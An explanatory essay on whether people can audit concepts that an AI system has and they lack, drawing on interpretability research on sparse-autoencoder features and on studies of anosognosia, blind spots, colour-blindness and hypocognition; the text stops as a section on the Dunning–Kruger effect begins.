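# Can humans audit AI concepts that they do not have?

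## What does it mean for an AI system to have a concept that people lack?

An AI system built on a neural network learns from data how to tell cases apart, and its developers do not choose which distinctions it learns. Many of these are familiar, such as the difference between praise and complaint, but some may be ones that no one has ever thought of. Many researchers hope to check AI systems for danger using interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn by examining their internal workings. It therefore matters whether people can inspect a distinction they lack.

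A small version of the problem already exists. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, using a public catalogue that splits the activity of each of its 32 layers into some 32,000 "features". They could turn a feature up or down and read what the model then wrote. One feature responded to coffee, and with that feature turned up the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee, where it had previously written about a margarita. But they also came across many features that looked formally just like the useful ones and for which they had no meaningful interpretation. These were not "dead" features, the kind that never activate or that change nothing. Each came with a machine-written description, yet neither the text that activated the feature nor the effect of turning it up fitted that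 description. Someone who inspects such a feature has its number and its layer, can record when it is active and can see the output shift, and still cannot say what the feature is about. (Ronge and colleagues worked from small text samples, so a larger sample might have cleared up some of these cases.)

### Concepts, representations and features

A concept is a reusable distinction that a person or system draws among cases and uses to predict or act. It does not require a word. A mechanic who can hear that an engine will soon fail has a concept of that sound, even if she can't name it.

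Researchers look for a neural network's concepts in its activations, the numbers that its units take on as it processes an input. An internal representation is a pattern in those activations that tracks some regularity and takes part in the network's computation. The second condition matters because, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*, a network with N possible internal states allows 2^N ways of dividing those states in two, and most of these divisions play no part in anything the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter test, taken from Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern to represent a plural subject, for example, the activations must carry information about whether the subject is plural. Removing that information must make the model worse at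 a task such as choosing the verb. Copying the pattern from a plural sentence into a singular one must also make the model more likely to treat the singular subject as plural, because something that can represent must also be able to misrepresent.

A feature is a single unit, or a single direction in the activations (a fixed weighted combination of units), that researchers isolate and study as a candidate concept, before it has passed any test of whether it is one. An audit is an inspection meant to establish what a system represents and whether that makes the system unsafe or unreliable.

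Auditors have long relied on the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's activations. They collect sentences, label each one as, for example, true or false, run the sentences through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued what activations contain. Because someone has to supply the labels, a probe can look only for a concept that the auditor already has.

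A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples, is a separate network that rewrites the activations of the model under study as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The motivation, as OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* explains, is that any one context involves only a small fraction of all concepts. The autoencoder converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z (eight times as long in the Llama catalogue), then uses z to rebuild an approximation x̂ of the original. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises differences between x and x̂. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each entry of z is a feature with its own direction in the original activations.

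The features in the dictionary come without names. Usually, a language model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The description scores higher the closer its predictions are. So the method still needs human vocabulary, though at a later stage than a probe does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses such a dictionary is also committed to the theory that features are sparse and that the network encodes them as directions. An explanation's residual is whatever it fails to account for in a system's activations or behaviour, and nobody knows how much these dictionaries miss. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers built one with about 34 million features for a 2024 study and believed that a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger.

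### Kim's diagram

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, called H and M.

The overlap holds distinctions that both people and AI systems draw. Researchers have found apparent examples in many systems, including correlates of king safety in chess engines. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that the match is ever exact. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activation correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text. They would rather treat it as a machine concept that partly overlaps with the human one. They expect this difference but do not measure it. One of the Llama features shows what such a mismatch can look like. It was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin", because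 it responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and prompted the model with a funeral at which five people "lowered the", the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". "References to coffee" is an approximate label, a human description that only partly matches what a feature responds to.

H minus M is the set of concepts that people have and the machine lacks. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim includes in this set the values that people care about but a machine has no vocabulary to express.

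M minus H contains machine-unique concepts, which an AI system has and no human currently has. Kim's example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players. Kim says that people can perhaps explain it in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because a program that examines many continuations could find a single strong move without using any reusable distinction. Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept.

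Pierucci and colleagues define the regions differently. Their H is the part of M that people can interpret, so it lies wholly inside M, and they call the rest of M "xeno-representations". This definition suits a search for unfamiliar structure inside a model, but it omits the concepts that the system lacks, which are important to an auditor.

### Degrees of lack

People can lack a concept in different ways, some of which make an audit much harder than others. In the mildest case, they have the concept but no single word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can still see the difference and describe it in two words. Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and models share neologisms, new words that let both refer to the same concept, but they note that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding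 it.

A harder case is a concept that nobody has formed yet but that people would understand once someone explained it. For example, Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Artiles and others on research directions that are scientifically coherent but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with.

Some concepts would be learnable only by specialists, like the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero. Kim, who is not a chess professional, says she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand one of them. The outcome of auditing such concepts depends on who does the audit, and for many subjects few people may be qualified.

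The last category is concepts that no human could learn, if any exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine concept "alien" when people cannot effectively translate it into human terms, and they leave open whether AI systems have many such concepts. The word does not always mean unlearnable, since Hewitt and colleagues describe the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable".

An auditor who finds a feature without a label cannot tell from that alone which of these situations they are in, or whether people lack the concept at all. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well. They suggested that such a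 neuron might represent a single concept that humans have no words for, or that it might respond to many distinct concepts. In the second case, every one of those concepts could be ordinary.

A feature can also go unexplained for a time even though people have the concept it represents. Many sparse-autoencoder features are active on a large share of text, and researchers had suspected that these were by-products of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some of them have functions people can easily describe, such as tracking position in the text or marking parts of speech. The number of unexplained features therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of M minus H.

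### Five tasks in an audit

An audit of an unfamiliar concept involves five tasks: detecting that the system draws some distinction, locating it in the network, predicting when it will be active, saying what it means, and judging whether it is harmful. Pierucci and colleagues use a coarser division between identification (locating a representation and measuring its effects) and interpretation (saying in human terms what it stands for). The finer division is useful because an auditor can succeed at one task and fail at the next.

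People can detect a concept they lack from an AI system's behaviour alone. Observers could tell from Move 37 that something unusual might be at work in AlphaGo, but not where in the network to look for it.

An auditor who has located a feature may still wrongly predict when it will be active. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed to stand for words beginning with S but stayed inactive on the word "short". An auditor who relied on this feature would have had no warning of the gap. A separate feature, specific to "short", was carrying the information that the word starts with S. Switching off this specific feature had a far larger effect than switching off any other. When the researchers first removed the component that a probe had tied to "starts with S", switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. This happens because training rewards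 having few active features, and one feature can cover both "short" and "starts with S".

Knowing when a feature is active does not settle what it means, either. Another Llama feature had the description "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but Ronge and colleagues found that it fit the exposure of a photograph equally well. They suggest that the feature may combine several human concepts, the automatic description may be wrong, or the steering may have failed. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a harder case, a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the reading of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" would be a reasonable approximate label, but the model might still be grouping the cases by some more specific relation. Nobody has observed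 this feature, but the example shows how interpretation could fail even after everything else had gone well.

A correct label does not settle whether a feature is harmful, because harm depends on what the model does with the feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines two published features that separate entities a language model knows from entities it does not. On 800 test entities, the features scored 0.874 and 0.745, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Setting the "unknown entity" feature far above its natural range clearly changed the model's behaviour, but setting it to a high value within that range did not. Copying the model's full internal state at one point from a prompt with a common name into a prompt with a rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Copying only the value of the "known entity" feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable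 from zero. The labels fit, and an extreme value can change the model's behaviour, but the model does not appear to rely on these features.

A feature can also matter without being necessary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features that each respond to one person's name when it is the indirect object of a sentence. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on average (a logit is the raw score from which a model computes probabilities), and only on prompts with that name. When fifteen were removed together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. If features like these represented something dangerous, an auditor could raise an alarm over one that the model does not use, or remove fifteen that it does use and leave the dangerous behaviour almost unchanged.

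### Two directions of error

An auditor may lack a concept that the system has (M minus H), or may fail to see that the system lacks a concept that people have (H minus M). Kim's talk gives an example of the second problem, involving saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In 2018 she and her colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, which made its predictions random too, yet its saliency maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of the intact network. A person who saw a sensible outline of a bird in one of these maps could have concluded that the network had a concept of birds, even though its predictions were random. Kim explains the mistake by saying that researchers, herself included, had pretended that M equals H.

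One approximate label can conceal both errors. If Hewitt and colleagues are right about the sentiment neuron, an auditor who labels it "sentiment" credits the system with a human concept it may not have and stops looking for the concept it does have.

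## Why do people fail to notice deficits in their own perception?

An auditor who has settled on a wrong label will keep looking only if something suggests the label is wrong. Neurologists and psychologists have studied people in a similar position for more than a century, people who lack an ability and do not know it. These people have a missing sense or damage to the brain's monitoring of the body, rather than a missing concept. But their cases are well documented, and researchers could establish independently what each person lacked.

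### Patients who deny paralysis or blindness

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski described two patients whose left side was paralysed after a stroke in the right half of the brain. He wrote that they "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis, as the review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025) recounts. Babinski coined the word anosognosia, which now refers to a person's unawareness of any neurological deficit they have. In severe cases, patients do not acknowledge the paralysis even when a doctor asks them to clap, and they may claim to have made movements they did not make.

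Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), followed 58 patients with weakness or paralysis on the left side after a right-hemisphere stroke. The interviewer asked a general question, then asked about the arm, then asked the patient to move it. Patients counted as anosognosic if they admitted the problem only after trying to move the arm, or not even then. By this criterion, 32% were anosognosic at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months. From what patients remembered, the researchers estimated that almost two thirds had been unaware of the problem when the stroke began. A review, *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026), gives a lower rate, 10–18%, for acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. The timing of the interview probably explains part of the difference.

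Overconfidence alone does not explain why the patients were unaware of their paralysis. Vocat and colleagues also asked them to estimate how many words they could produce in a verbal test. On average, the estimates were about four words too high before the test and two too high just after it, but they were unrelated to how unaware the patient was of the paralysis. A patient can also recognise that their leg is paralysed but deny that their arm is.

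In Anton syndrome, patients who have lost their sight through damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain deny that they are blind. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied any loss of vision and invented descriptions of her surroundings. This kind of blindness does not always lead to denial. The patient in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, a 57-year-old man, could perceive only light after strokes five years earlier, and he was aware of the loss at that time. He developed Anton syndrome only after a further stroke. Something besides the loss of sight must therefore contribute to the denial.

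### Competing explanations of the denial

The neurologist David Levine proposed in 1990 that losing a function produces no immediate experience of loss. On this "discovery" account, patients have to learn of the loss by observing their own failures or inferring it from other evidence, and a stroke can also take away their ability to do so. A patient with a paralyzed arm who has also lost proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, cannot feel that the arm has stayed still. If the patient also has neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, they may not see it either.

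Much of what Vocat and colleagues found fits this account. At three days, 14 of the 18 patients with both severe proprioceptive loss and severe neglect were unaware of their paralysis, compared with 8 of the 16 who had one of these problems and 2 of the 14 who had neither. These counts add up to half the patients, so they must use a looser criterion than the 32% figure. Some patients also recover awareness when they try to move, as we would expect if they have to discover the paralysis. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review an experiment in which Adair and colleagues used a barbiturate injection to cause temporary paralysis, and unawareness of it, in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. Three of the four became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move, and the fourth did so only after also seeing the result.

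But the discovery account does not explain every case. Eight patients in Vocat's group had the maximum score for proprioceptive loss but still mentioned their weakness in reply to the first, general question. One anosognosic patient had almost normal proprioception, and another showed no sign of neglect. An earlier study of 97 patients, *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986), had also found that unawareness could occur without these deficits, and vice versa. The account has particular trouble explaining patients who keep denying their paralysis even after a failed attempt to move has given them evidence of it.

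A second group of theories explains anosognosia by how the brain monitors movement. When a healthy person plans a movement, the brain predicts how it should feel and compares the prediction with feedback from the senses. A large mismatch makes the person aware that the movement has failed. Kenneth Heilman proposed that anosognosic patients never form an intention to move, so the brain makes no prediction that feedback could contradict. Chris Frith and colleagues, and later Anna Berti and colleagues, argued that patients do form the intention and the prediction. According to Frith's group, the contrary feedback does not arrive, while Berti's group argues that the comparison mechanism is damaged. In both accounts, the patient would have the normal experience of having moved.

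An experiment by Fotopoulou and colleagues in 2008 supports the view that anosognosic patients still form intentions to move. The researchers gave four anosognosic patients and four patients who knew they were paralysed a realistic rubber hand, which the patients took for their own left hand. In the critical condition, the researchers told the patient to move the hand but kept it still. The anosognosic patients were more likely to say that the hand had moved when they had meant to move it than when they expected the experimenter to move it or expected no movement. The patients who knew they were paralysed did not report any movement. Neither neglect nor a general inability to spot contradictions can explain this result, because the same anosognosic patients could see that the hand was still when they had not planned to move it.

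Jenkinson and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2009 with eight anosognosic patients. They asked the patients how they would grasp a handle with the paralysed hand, and counted an answer as correct if it mirrored the good hand's grip. The patients were correct about 80% of the time, no worse than ten paralysed patients without anosognosia. Both experiments were small, but together they are evidence against Heilman's theory that patients cannot plan the movement at all.

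A fault in monitoring can explain why someone trying to move an arm believes that it has moved. It less clearly explains why a patient who has just fallen while trying to get out of bed still expects to be able to walk. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou accept that other impairments must be present too. More recent theories add a failure to update beliefs. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies that found damage to several long-distance connections in the brain, beyond the areas that control movement.

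False experience may also replace the missing information. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* describes how patients confabulate, filling in the missing sensory input with false accounts without intending to deceive. Residual visual processing may help make these accounts convincing. Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013), in *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"*, studied a 69-year-old who was blind in the upper half of the visual field and insisted that nothing was wrong. The patient gave no deliberate response to anything shown there, but reacted faster to a stimulus in the lower half if an identical one had just appeared in the blind half. Based on this single patient, Carota and colleagues suggest that denying blindness on both sides may require both this residual vision and damage to the right hemisphere. The cause of Anton syndrome remains unknown.

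Most of the evidence suggests that refusing to admit a known deficit is not the main cause of anosognosia, although Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued in the 1950s that it was a psychological defence. In Vocat's patients, anosognosia had no relation to optimism or to self-reported personality and mood. People whose paralysis comes from damage to the nerves outside the brain almost never deny it, although they have as much reason to want to. Cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can briefly remove the denial, and it is hard to see why it would remove a motive for denying the paralysis.

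Motivation may still play some part. Fotopoulou and colleagues showed one severely anosognosic patient a video of herself being interviewed about her paralysis and failing to reach with her left hand. Her awareness returned suddenly and permanently, and her mood worsened. She said afterwards that she had kept hoping she could move. The video may instead have worked because it let her see the arm from outside, while she was not trying to move it. In 2004, Anthony Marcel and colleagues found that some patients who overrated their own ability to walk gave a more realistic answer when the examiner asked how well he himself would walk "if I was in your present state".

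### Blind patches that people do not see

Damaged monitoring cannot fully explain unawareness, because people with healthy brains also fail to notice gaps in their vision. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, because there are no light-sensitive cells there. According to *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* (Peli, Goldstein and Jung, 2023), the blind spot measures about 5 by 7 degrees and lies about 15 degrees outward from where the eye is looking. When both eyes are open, each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot, but people do not see a hole even with one eye closed.

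The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered the blind spot in the 1660s through anatomy. He knew from dissections that the optic nerve enters the eye to one side of the centre, and he wanted to know what happened to light that fell there. He closed one eye, looked steadily at a small piece of paper, placed a second piece to the side, and found a position where it vanished.

Many people with eye disease do not see their much larger blind areas either. Medical illustrations usually show these areas as black patches over a scene. Peli and colleagues review a study of 50 patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. All 50 said such pictures did not look like what they saw, and 26% reported no visible loss. In another study, most patients with macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, were completely unaware of a loss in their visual field, even a very large one,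 though 44% said that objects sometimes disappeared.

Estimates of how many stroke patients are unaware of visual field loss vary widely. The systematic review *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* cites one study in which 62% of patients with loss on one side of the visual field were unaware of it. Celesia and colleagues, who ran that study, attributed most of these cases to a failure to discover the loss. A second study found 19%. In a third, 16% of 479 patients with field loss did not complain of it. Patients may notice a loss without complaining of it, so the third figure does not measure quite the same thing.

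One common explanation for why people see an unbroken scene despite a gap in their vision is filling-in, in which the visual system extends the surrounding colour or pattern across the gap. Peli and colleagues propose instead that the visual system leaves out the missing part and the surroundings close up over it, as when someone cuts a strip from a photograph and joins the edges. This "carving" hypothesis predicts that things near a gap will look too small, and there is some evidence that they do. Patients with a small blind area near the centre of vision have reported that one of a person's shoulders looked narrower than the other, and a line that passes through the normal blind spot looks shorter than an equal line beside it. The few reported distortions do not settle the matter, and Peli and colleagues offer carving as a hypothesis for clinical tests.

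This may also explain why people rarely fail to notice a damaged nerve to the arm but often miss a damaged optic nerve. A person who tries to lift a limp arm expects it to move, and it doesn't. A person with a blind patch usually doesn't expect to see anything in particular there, so what they see doesn't conflict with any expectation.

To find a gap in a patient's vision, an examiner needs information that the patient lacks. In perimetry, the standard test, the patient stares at a fixed point and reports each light they see, while the examiner knows where every light appeared. The patient must keep staring at that point because eye movements can hide the gap. In *Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks*, a patient who was unaware in daily life of vision loss on the left side could read the smallest letters on both sides when the test did not check where the eyes were pointing.

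### Lifelong lacks that people discover late

Someone born without an ability has no earlier experience to compare with the present. John Dalton, the English chemist, was in his mid-twenties when he realised that he was colour-blind. He had noticed that other people used colour words in ways that seemed wrong to him, but had attributed this to poor naming. Then, in 1792, he found that a pink geranium looked red by candlelight, though it had looked sky-blue to him by day. When he asked his friends about the change, they said the colour was much the same in either light, and only his brother saw what he did.

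Dalton's case also shows that a person can correctly detect a deficit but explain it wrongly. In *Extraordinary Facts Relating to the Vision of Colours*, which he read to a learned society in Manchester in 1794, he proposed that the fluid in his eyes was tinted blue and absorbed red light. After Dalton died in 1844, his doctor examined his eyes and found the fluid clear. In 1995, David Hunt and colleagues extracted DNA from the preserved tissue and concluded that Dalton had lacked the pigment that responds to middle wavelengths of light.

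Aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will, is harder to discover because nobody can see another person's mental images. In 1880 Francis Galton asked acquaintances to picture their breakfast table and describe what they saw. Many of the scientists among them replied that they had no such images and thought him fanciful for taking the phrase "mental imagery" literally. Galton compared them to a colour-blind man who has not discovered his defect.

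Adam Zeman and colleagues named the condition aphantasia in 2015, when they described 21 people who had contacted them after reading a magazine article about a man who had lost his mental imagery. Most had learned in their teens or twenties, from conversation or reading, that other people have something like a visual experience when they picture a scene. Before learning this, a person can easily take phrases like "the mind's eye" for figures of speech.

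These reports don't establish whether people with aphantasia lack images or only describe them differently. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested this without relying on such descriptions. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see only one at a time, and most are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. In 15 people with aphantasia, trying to imagine a picture had almost no such effect on average. This result supports their reports, but Keogh and Pearson had to know what imagery normally does before they could test for its absence.

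People who have never had a sense of smell can also go years without knowing it. A child can learn from others that roses smell pleasant and rubbish does not, and say so at the right moments. Kallmann syndrome is a genetic condition that causes delayed or absent puberty and a weak or missing sense of smell. Many people who have it learn that their sense of smell is impaired only when a doctor tests them.

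In each of these conditions, people usually found out by comparing themselves with someone who had the ability, or through a test that such a person had designed. They also had clues, because the people around them already talked about colours, images and smells. Dalton lacked a sensation, but he knew that other people called only some things "red". Someone with hypocognition, the lack of a linguistic or cognitive representation for something, may have normal senses and undamaged monitoring, so the theories about failed movement explain little about that condition. But the starting point of Levine's account still applies, which is that an absence gives no signal of itself and a person has to infer it from something else.

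For a machine-unique concept, no human can reveal the deficit as Dalton's friends did for him, because only the AI system draws the distinction. Mariotte's discovery of the blind spot is an encouraging precedent. Everyone has a blind spot, so nobody could have told him about his, but he found it because he had an independent reason to test a particular place.

### Overestimating what one would notice

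People with normal vision also have a poor idea of what they miss. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions. While they talked, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a different stranger took the first one's place behind it. About half the pedestrians continued the conversation without noticing the switch. Psychologists call such failures change blindness.

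In 2000 Levin and colleagues asked people whether they would notice changes of this kind. Most said they would, even for changes that observers in earlier experiments had very rarely detected. The researchers called this error "change blindness blindness". In later experiments, people still overestimated themselves after watching videos of the changes happening in real time, so the error does not come only from failing to picture the situation.

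Magicians rely on similar errors. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* describes this "blindness to our blindness" as one of the most striking features of people's knowledge of their own minds. Another of its examples is that most people never notice their lack of colour vision at the edges of the visual field.

People notice more changes when they look for them, but they do not expect looking to help. *Change blindness blindness*, a 2007 study by Melissa Beck, Levin and Bonnie Angelone, compared people who were looking for changes with people who were doing something else when a change occurred. Those who were not looking missed more, and the difference was greatest in complex scenes. People asked to predict the results expected equal success in both conditions, and someone who expects to notice a change anyway has little reason to look for it.

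## Do people notice when they lack an idea?

The pedestrians who missed the switch of strangers had every concept they needed to notice it. Someone who lacks an idea is worse off, because they can see the evidence without knowing what it is evidence of. The research on missing ideas is also less certain than the research on strokes and eye disease, because no test maps missing ideas the way perimetry maps a blind patch.

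### Grief in Tahiti

The anthropologist Robert Levy introduced the term hypocognition in 1973, in a field study of people in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti. He noticed that Tahitians who had suffered a painful loss expressed no lasting grief and described their feelings only vaguely, as sickness or feeling strange. In *Hypocognition*, a review for psychologists, Wu and Dunning (2018) present this as a case of people who feel sorrow but have no concept of it. Levy also claimed that the community deliberately kept such emotions hypocognitive to stop people from expressing them.

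This reading is open to doubt because Levy judged that these people were grieving by applying his own concept of grief. His observations would look the same if Tahitians had a different concept instead of none. They may have grouped the effects of a loss with illness. Wu and Dunning themselves warn that people readily see which of their own concepts another culture lacks, but overlook the concepts that fill the apparent gap. Tahitian has a word, *mo'emo'e*, for loneliness mixed with a sense of the uncanny, and few English speakers would think themselves deficient for not having one.

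Levy's claim about social control makes his evidence harder to interpret. If a community discourages talk of grief, people who understand grief will also say little about it. And someone would have to recognise grief to suppress it deliberately.

Wu and Dunning define hypocognition broadly. Someone who is hypocognitive of stress, for example, has few or no ideas about what causes it, what it leads to and how to relieve it. The definition covers both people who have never heard of stress and people who have heard of it but thought little about it. Most of the experiments test people who have thought little about a concept, so they are weaker evidence about people who don't have the concept at all.

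### Missing words and missing concepts

The definition also covers missing words and missing concepts, though a person can lack one and have the other. Most English speakers have no word for the warmth of a chair that someone has just left, but they recognize the sensation when someone mentions it.

*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested whether having separate words for colours changes how people tell them apart. Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). On each trial, Russian and English speakers saw three blue squares and had to decide quickly which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers were faster when the two shades had different Russian names than when they shared a name, especially if the shades were hard to tell apart. English speakers showed no such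 advantage on the same trials (Scientific American, *Our Language Affects What We See*).

The researchers then gave the participants a second task to do while they judged the colours. The Russian speakers lost their advantage when they had to rehearse digits silently, but kept it when they had to remember a spatial pattern. This suggests that they had been silently using the colour words to make their judgements. They could still do the task without the words, and so could the English speakers.

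The Russian speakers' advantage in the experiment was in speed, and only for shades on opposite sides of a word boundary. This is too limited to support what Wu and Dunning claim in Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns*, that having one word for blue puts English speakers at a "great perceptual disadvantage". *Language and Color Perception* describes a similar comparison between speakers of English and Korean, which has colour terms that English lacks. Only the Korean speakers did better with colours on opposite sides of the boundary between those terms, but both groups could detect equally small differences in colour.

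Words may affect an early stage of vision. In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) recorded the brain's automatic response to a change of colour. Greek has two basic words for blue, one for light blue and one for dark blue, and a change between these shades produced a larger response in Greek speakers than in English speakers.

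None of these comparisons shows that the words came first. A researcher quoted in BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* asked whether Russians have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct, or see it as distinct because they have the word. A simulation can test the direction of cause because the experimenter controls the words. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares a network that learned Russian-style colour labels with one that learned no labels. In the network with labels, the average number of visual neurons specific to one shade of blue rose from 26.4 to 29.1. Two shades of green had the same label, and the number of neurons they shared rose from 6.1 to 15.8. So labels can change how a network separates colours, at least in a model of the brain.

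Lacking a word can matter more when people have to remember something. The Pirahã of Amazonia have no words for exact numbers above two. Wu and Dunning cite experiments in which Pirahã participants could tell which of two bundles held more objects, but could not recall which was larger once the bundles were out of sight. An auditor who has no name for a feature may have similar trouble keeping track of it, even if they can point to it and see what it does.

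### What people see without the concept

People who lack a concept usually still make some sense of what they see, and their understanding feels complete. Wu and Dunning call this the totality illusion and illustrate it with a short text from a 1973 memory study. A man shaves carefully, puts on a conservative tie, studies the newspaper, discusses a washing machine with his wife and loses his temper when his car will not start. It reads like an ordinary morning, and nothing seems to be missing. Readers who then learn that the man is unemployed interpret the tie, the newspaper and the temper differently.

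Comparisons of experts and novices suggest how much people miss. In one study of lung X-rays, novice physicians reported three fewer findings per film than more experienced ones and noticed fewer relationships among the findings. Novices grouped physics problems by objects they involved, such as pulleys or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by principles such as the conservation of energy. Novice chess players recalled about a quarter as much of a position from a real game as experts did. In the original chess experiment, the experts' advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so they did not just have better memories.

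Dunning has also studied whether people can name a theme from examples of it. In a 2025 talk published in Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, he read out a list that included struggling with a can opener, bumping elbows at dinner and smudging ink while writing. The theme was being left-handed in a world built for right-handers. Almost two thirds of left-handers identified it, compared with a third of right-handers. In a similar test about everyday discrimination, half of the Black respondents recognised the theme within two examples, and half of the white respondents within five.

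This closely resembles labeling a feature by reading the passages that activate it. The right-handers all knew what left-handedness was, but most didn't think of it. Dunning suggested that many people in that position will have found some other reasonable theme. An auditor who did the same would have an approximate label and no obvious reason to doubt it.

*Invisibility of Social Privilege to Those Who Have It*, a set of eight studies by Wu and Dunning, extends this work to memory. Right-handers came up with fewer of the hassles that left-handers face. Men recalled fewer items than women did from a list of ways people protect themselves against violence, and fewer examples of gender discrimination from a recorded talk. White participants recalled fewer instances of racial discrimination from a list than Black participants did, and were slower than Asian participants to classify examples as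 discriminatory.

Motive could explain some of these results, since members of an advantaged group may prefer not to think about their advantages, but this is less plausible for handedness because right-handers have little to defend. The men in these studies also knew what discrimination was. The results are evidence that people with less experience of something notice and remember fewer instances of it, which is a milder problem than lacking the concept.

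People also replace what they do not understand with something they do. In experiments described in his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had British participants pass on a Native Canadian legend about a war between ghosts, each person retelling it to the next. The ghosts soon disappeared from the story, and spiritual wounds became physical ones. Specialists make a related error when they overuse a familiar concept, which Wu and Dunning call hypercognition. For example, cardiologists are more likely than infectious disease specialists to diagnose heart disease in the same case. Auditors who have spent years looking for deception in AI systems might likewise see it in features that represent something else.

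### Judging a search by what it found

Deanna Caputo and Dunning tested directly whether people allow for what they have missed. According to *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005), they gave hundreds of students tasks with many things to find. The tasks were to find words in a grid of letters (Boggle), a name that an artist had hidden in his pictures, or grammatical errors in a passage of text.

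Each student rated their own performance twice, first when they knew only what they had found, and again after the researchers told them about everything they had missed. The second ratings were far more accurate.

The first ratings went wrong because the students didn't know how many items they had missed. The share a student has found is *f*/(*f* + *m*), where *f* is the number of items found and *m* the number missed. Fifteen words is a good result if the grid contains 20 and a poor one if it contains 100, but the fifteen words look the same in either case. Jarrett introduces the research as evidence of an "ego-saving delusion", but the students' egos had not changed by the second rating, so the improvement suggests that ignorance was a large part of the problem.

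Of the experiments on whether people notice what they lack, this one comes closest to an auditor's situation. The students had no brain damage or missing sense, and unlike the pedestrians in the change blindness experiment, they were searching on purpose. They still had no good way to tell how much they had missed. An auditor who has explained 10,000 features likewise cannot tell from that number how many concepts the search missed.

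But the students had two advantages over an auditor. The researchers had a list of the correct answers, and nobody has one for a neural network. Caputo and Dunning made a similar point about designing a building or writing a poem, where no one can list all the possible solutions. The students could also recognise most of the missed items once someone pointed them out, because they knew what a word was and had only failed to find some in the grid. Someone who lacks the concept altogether may not see why an item belongs on the list.

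### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people often cannot recognise a good answer because doing so requires the same knowledge as producing one. A person who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and not notice the mistake. People who perform badly should therefore be especially poor at judging their own performance, which became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

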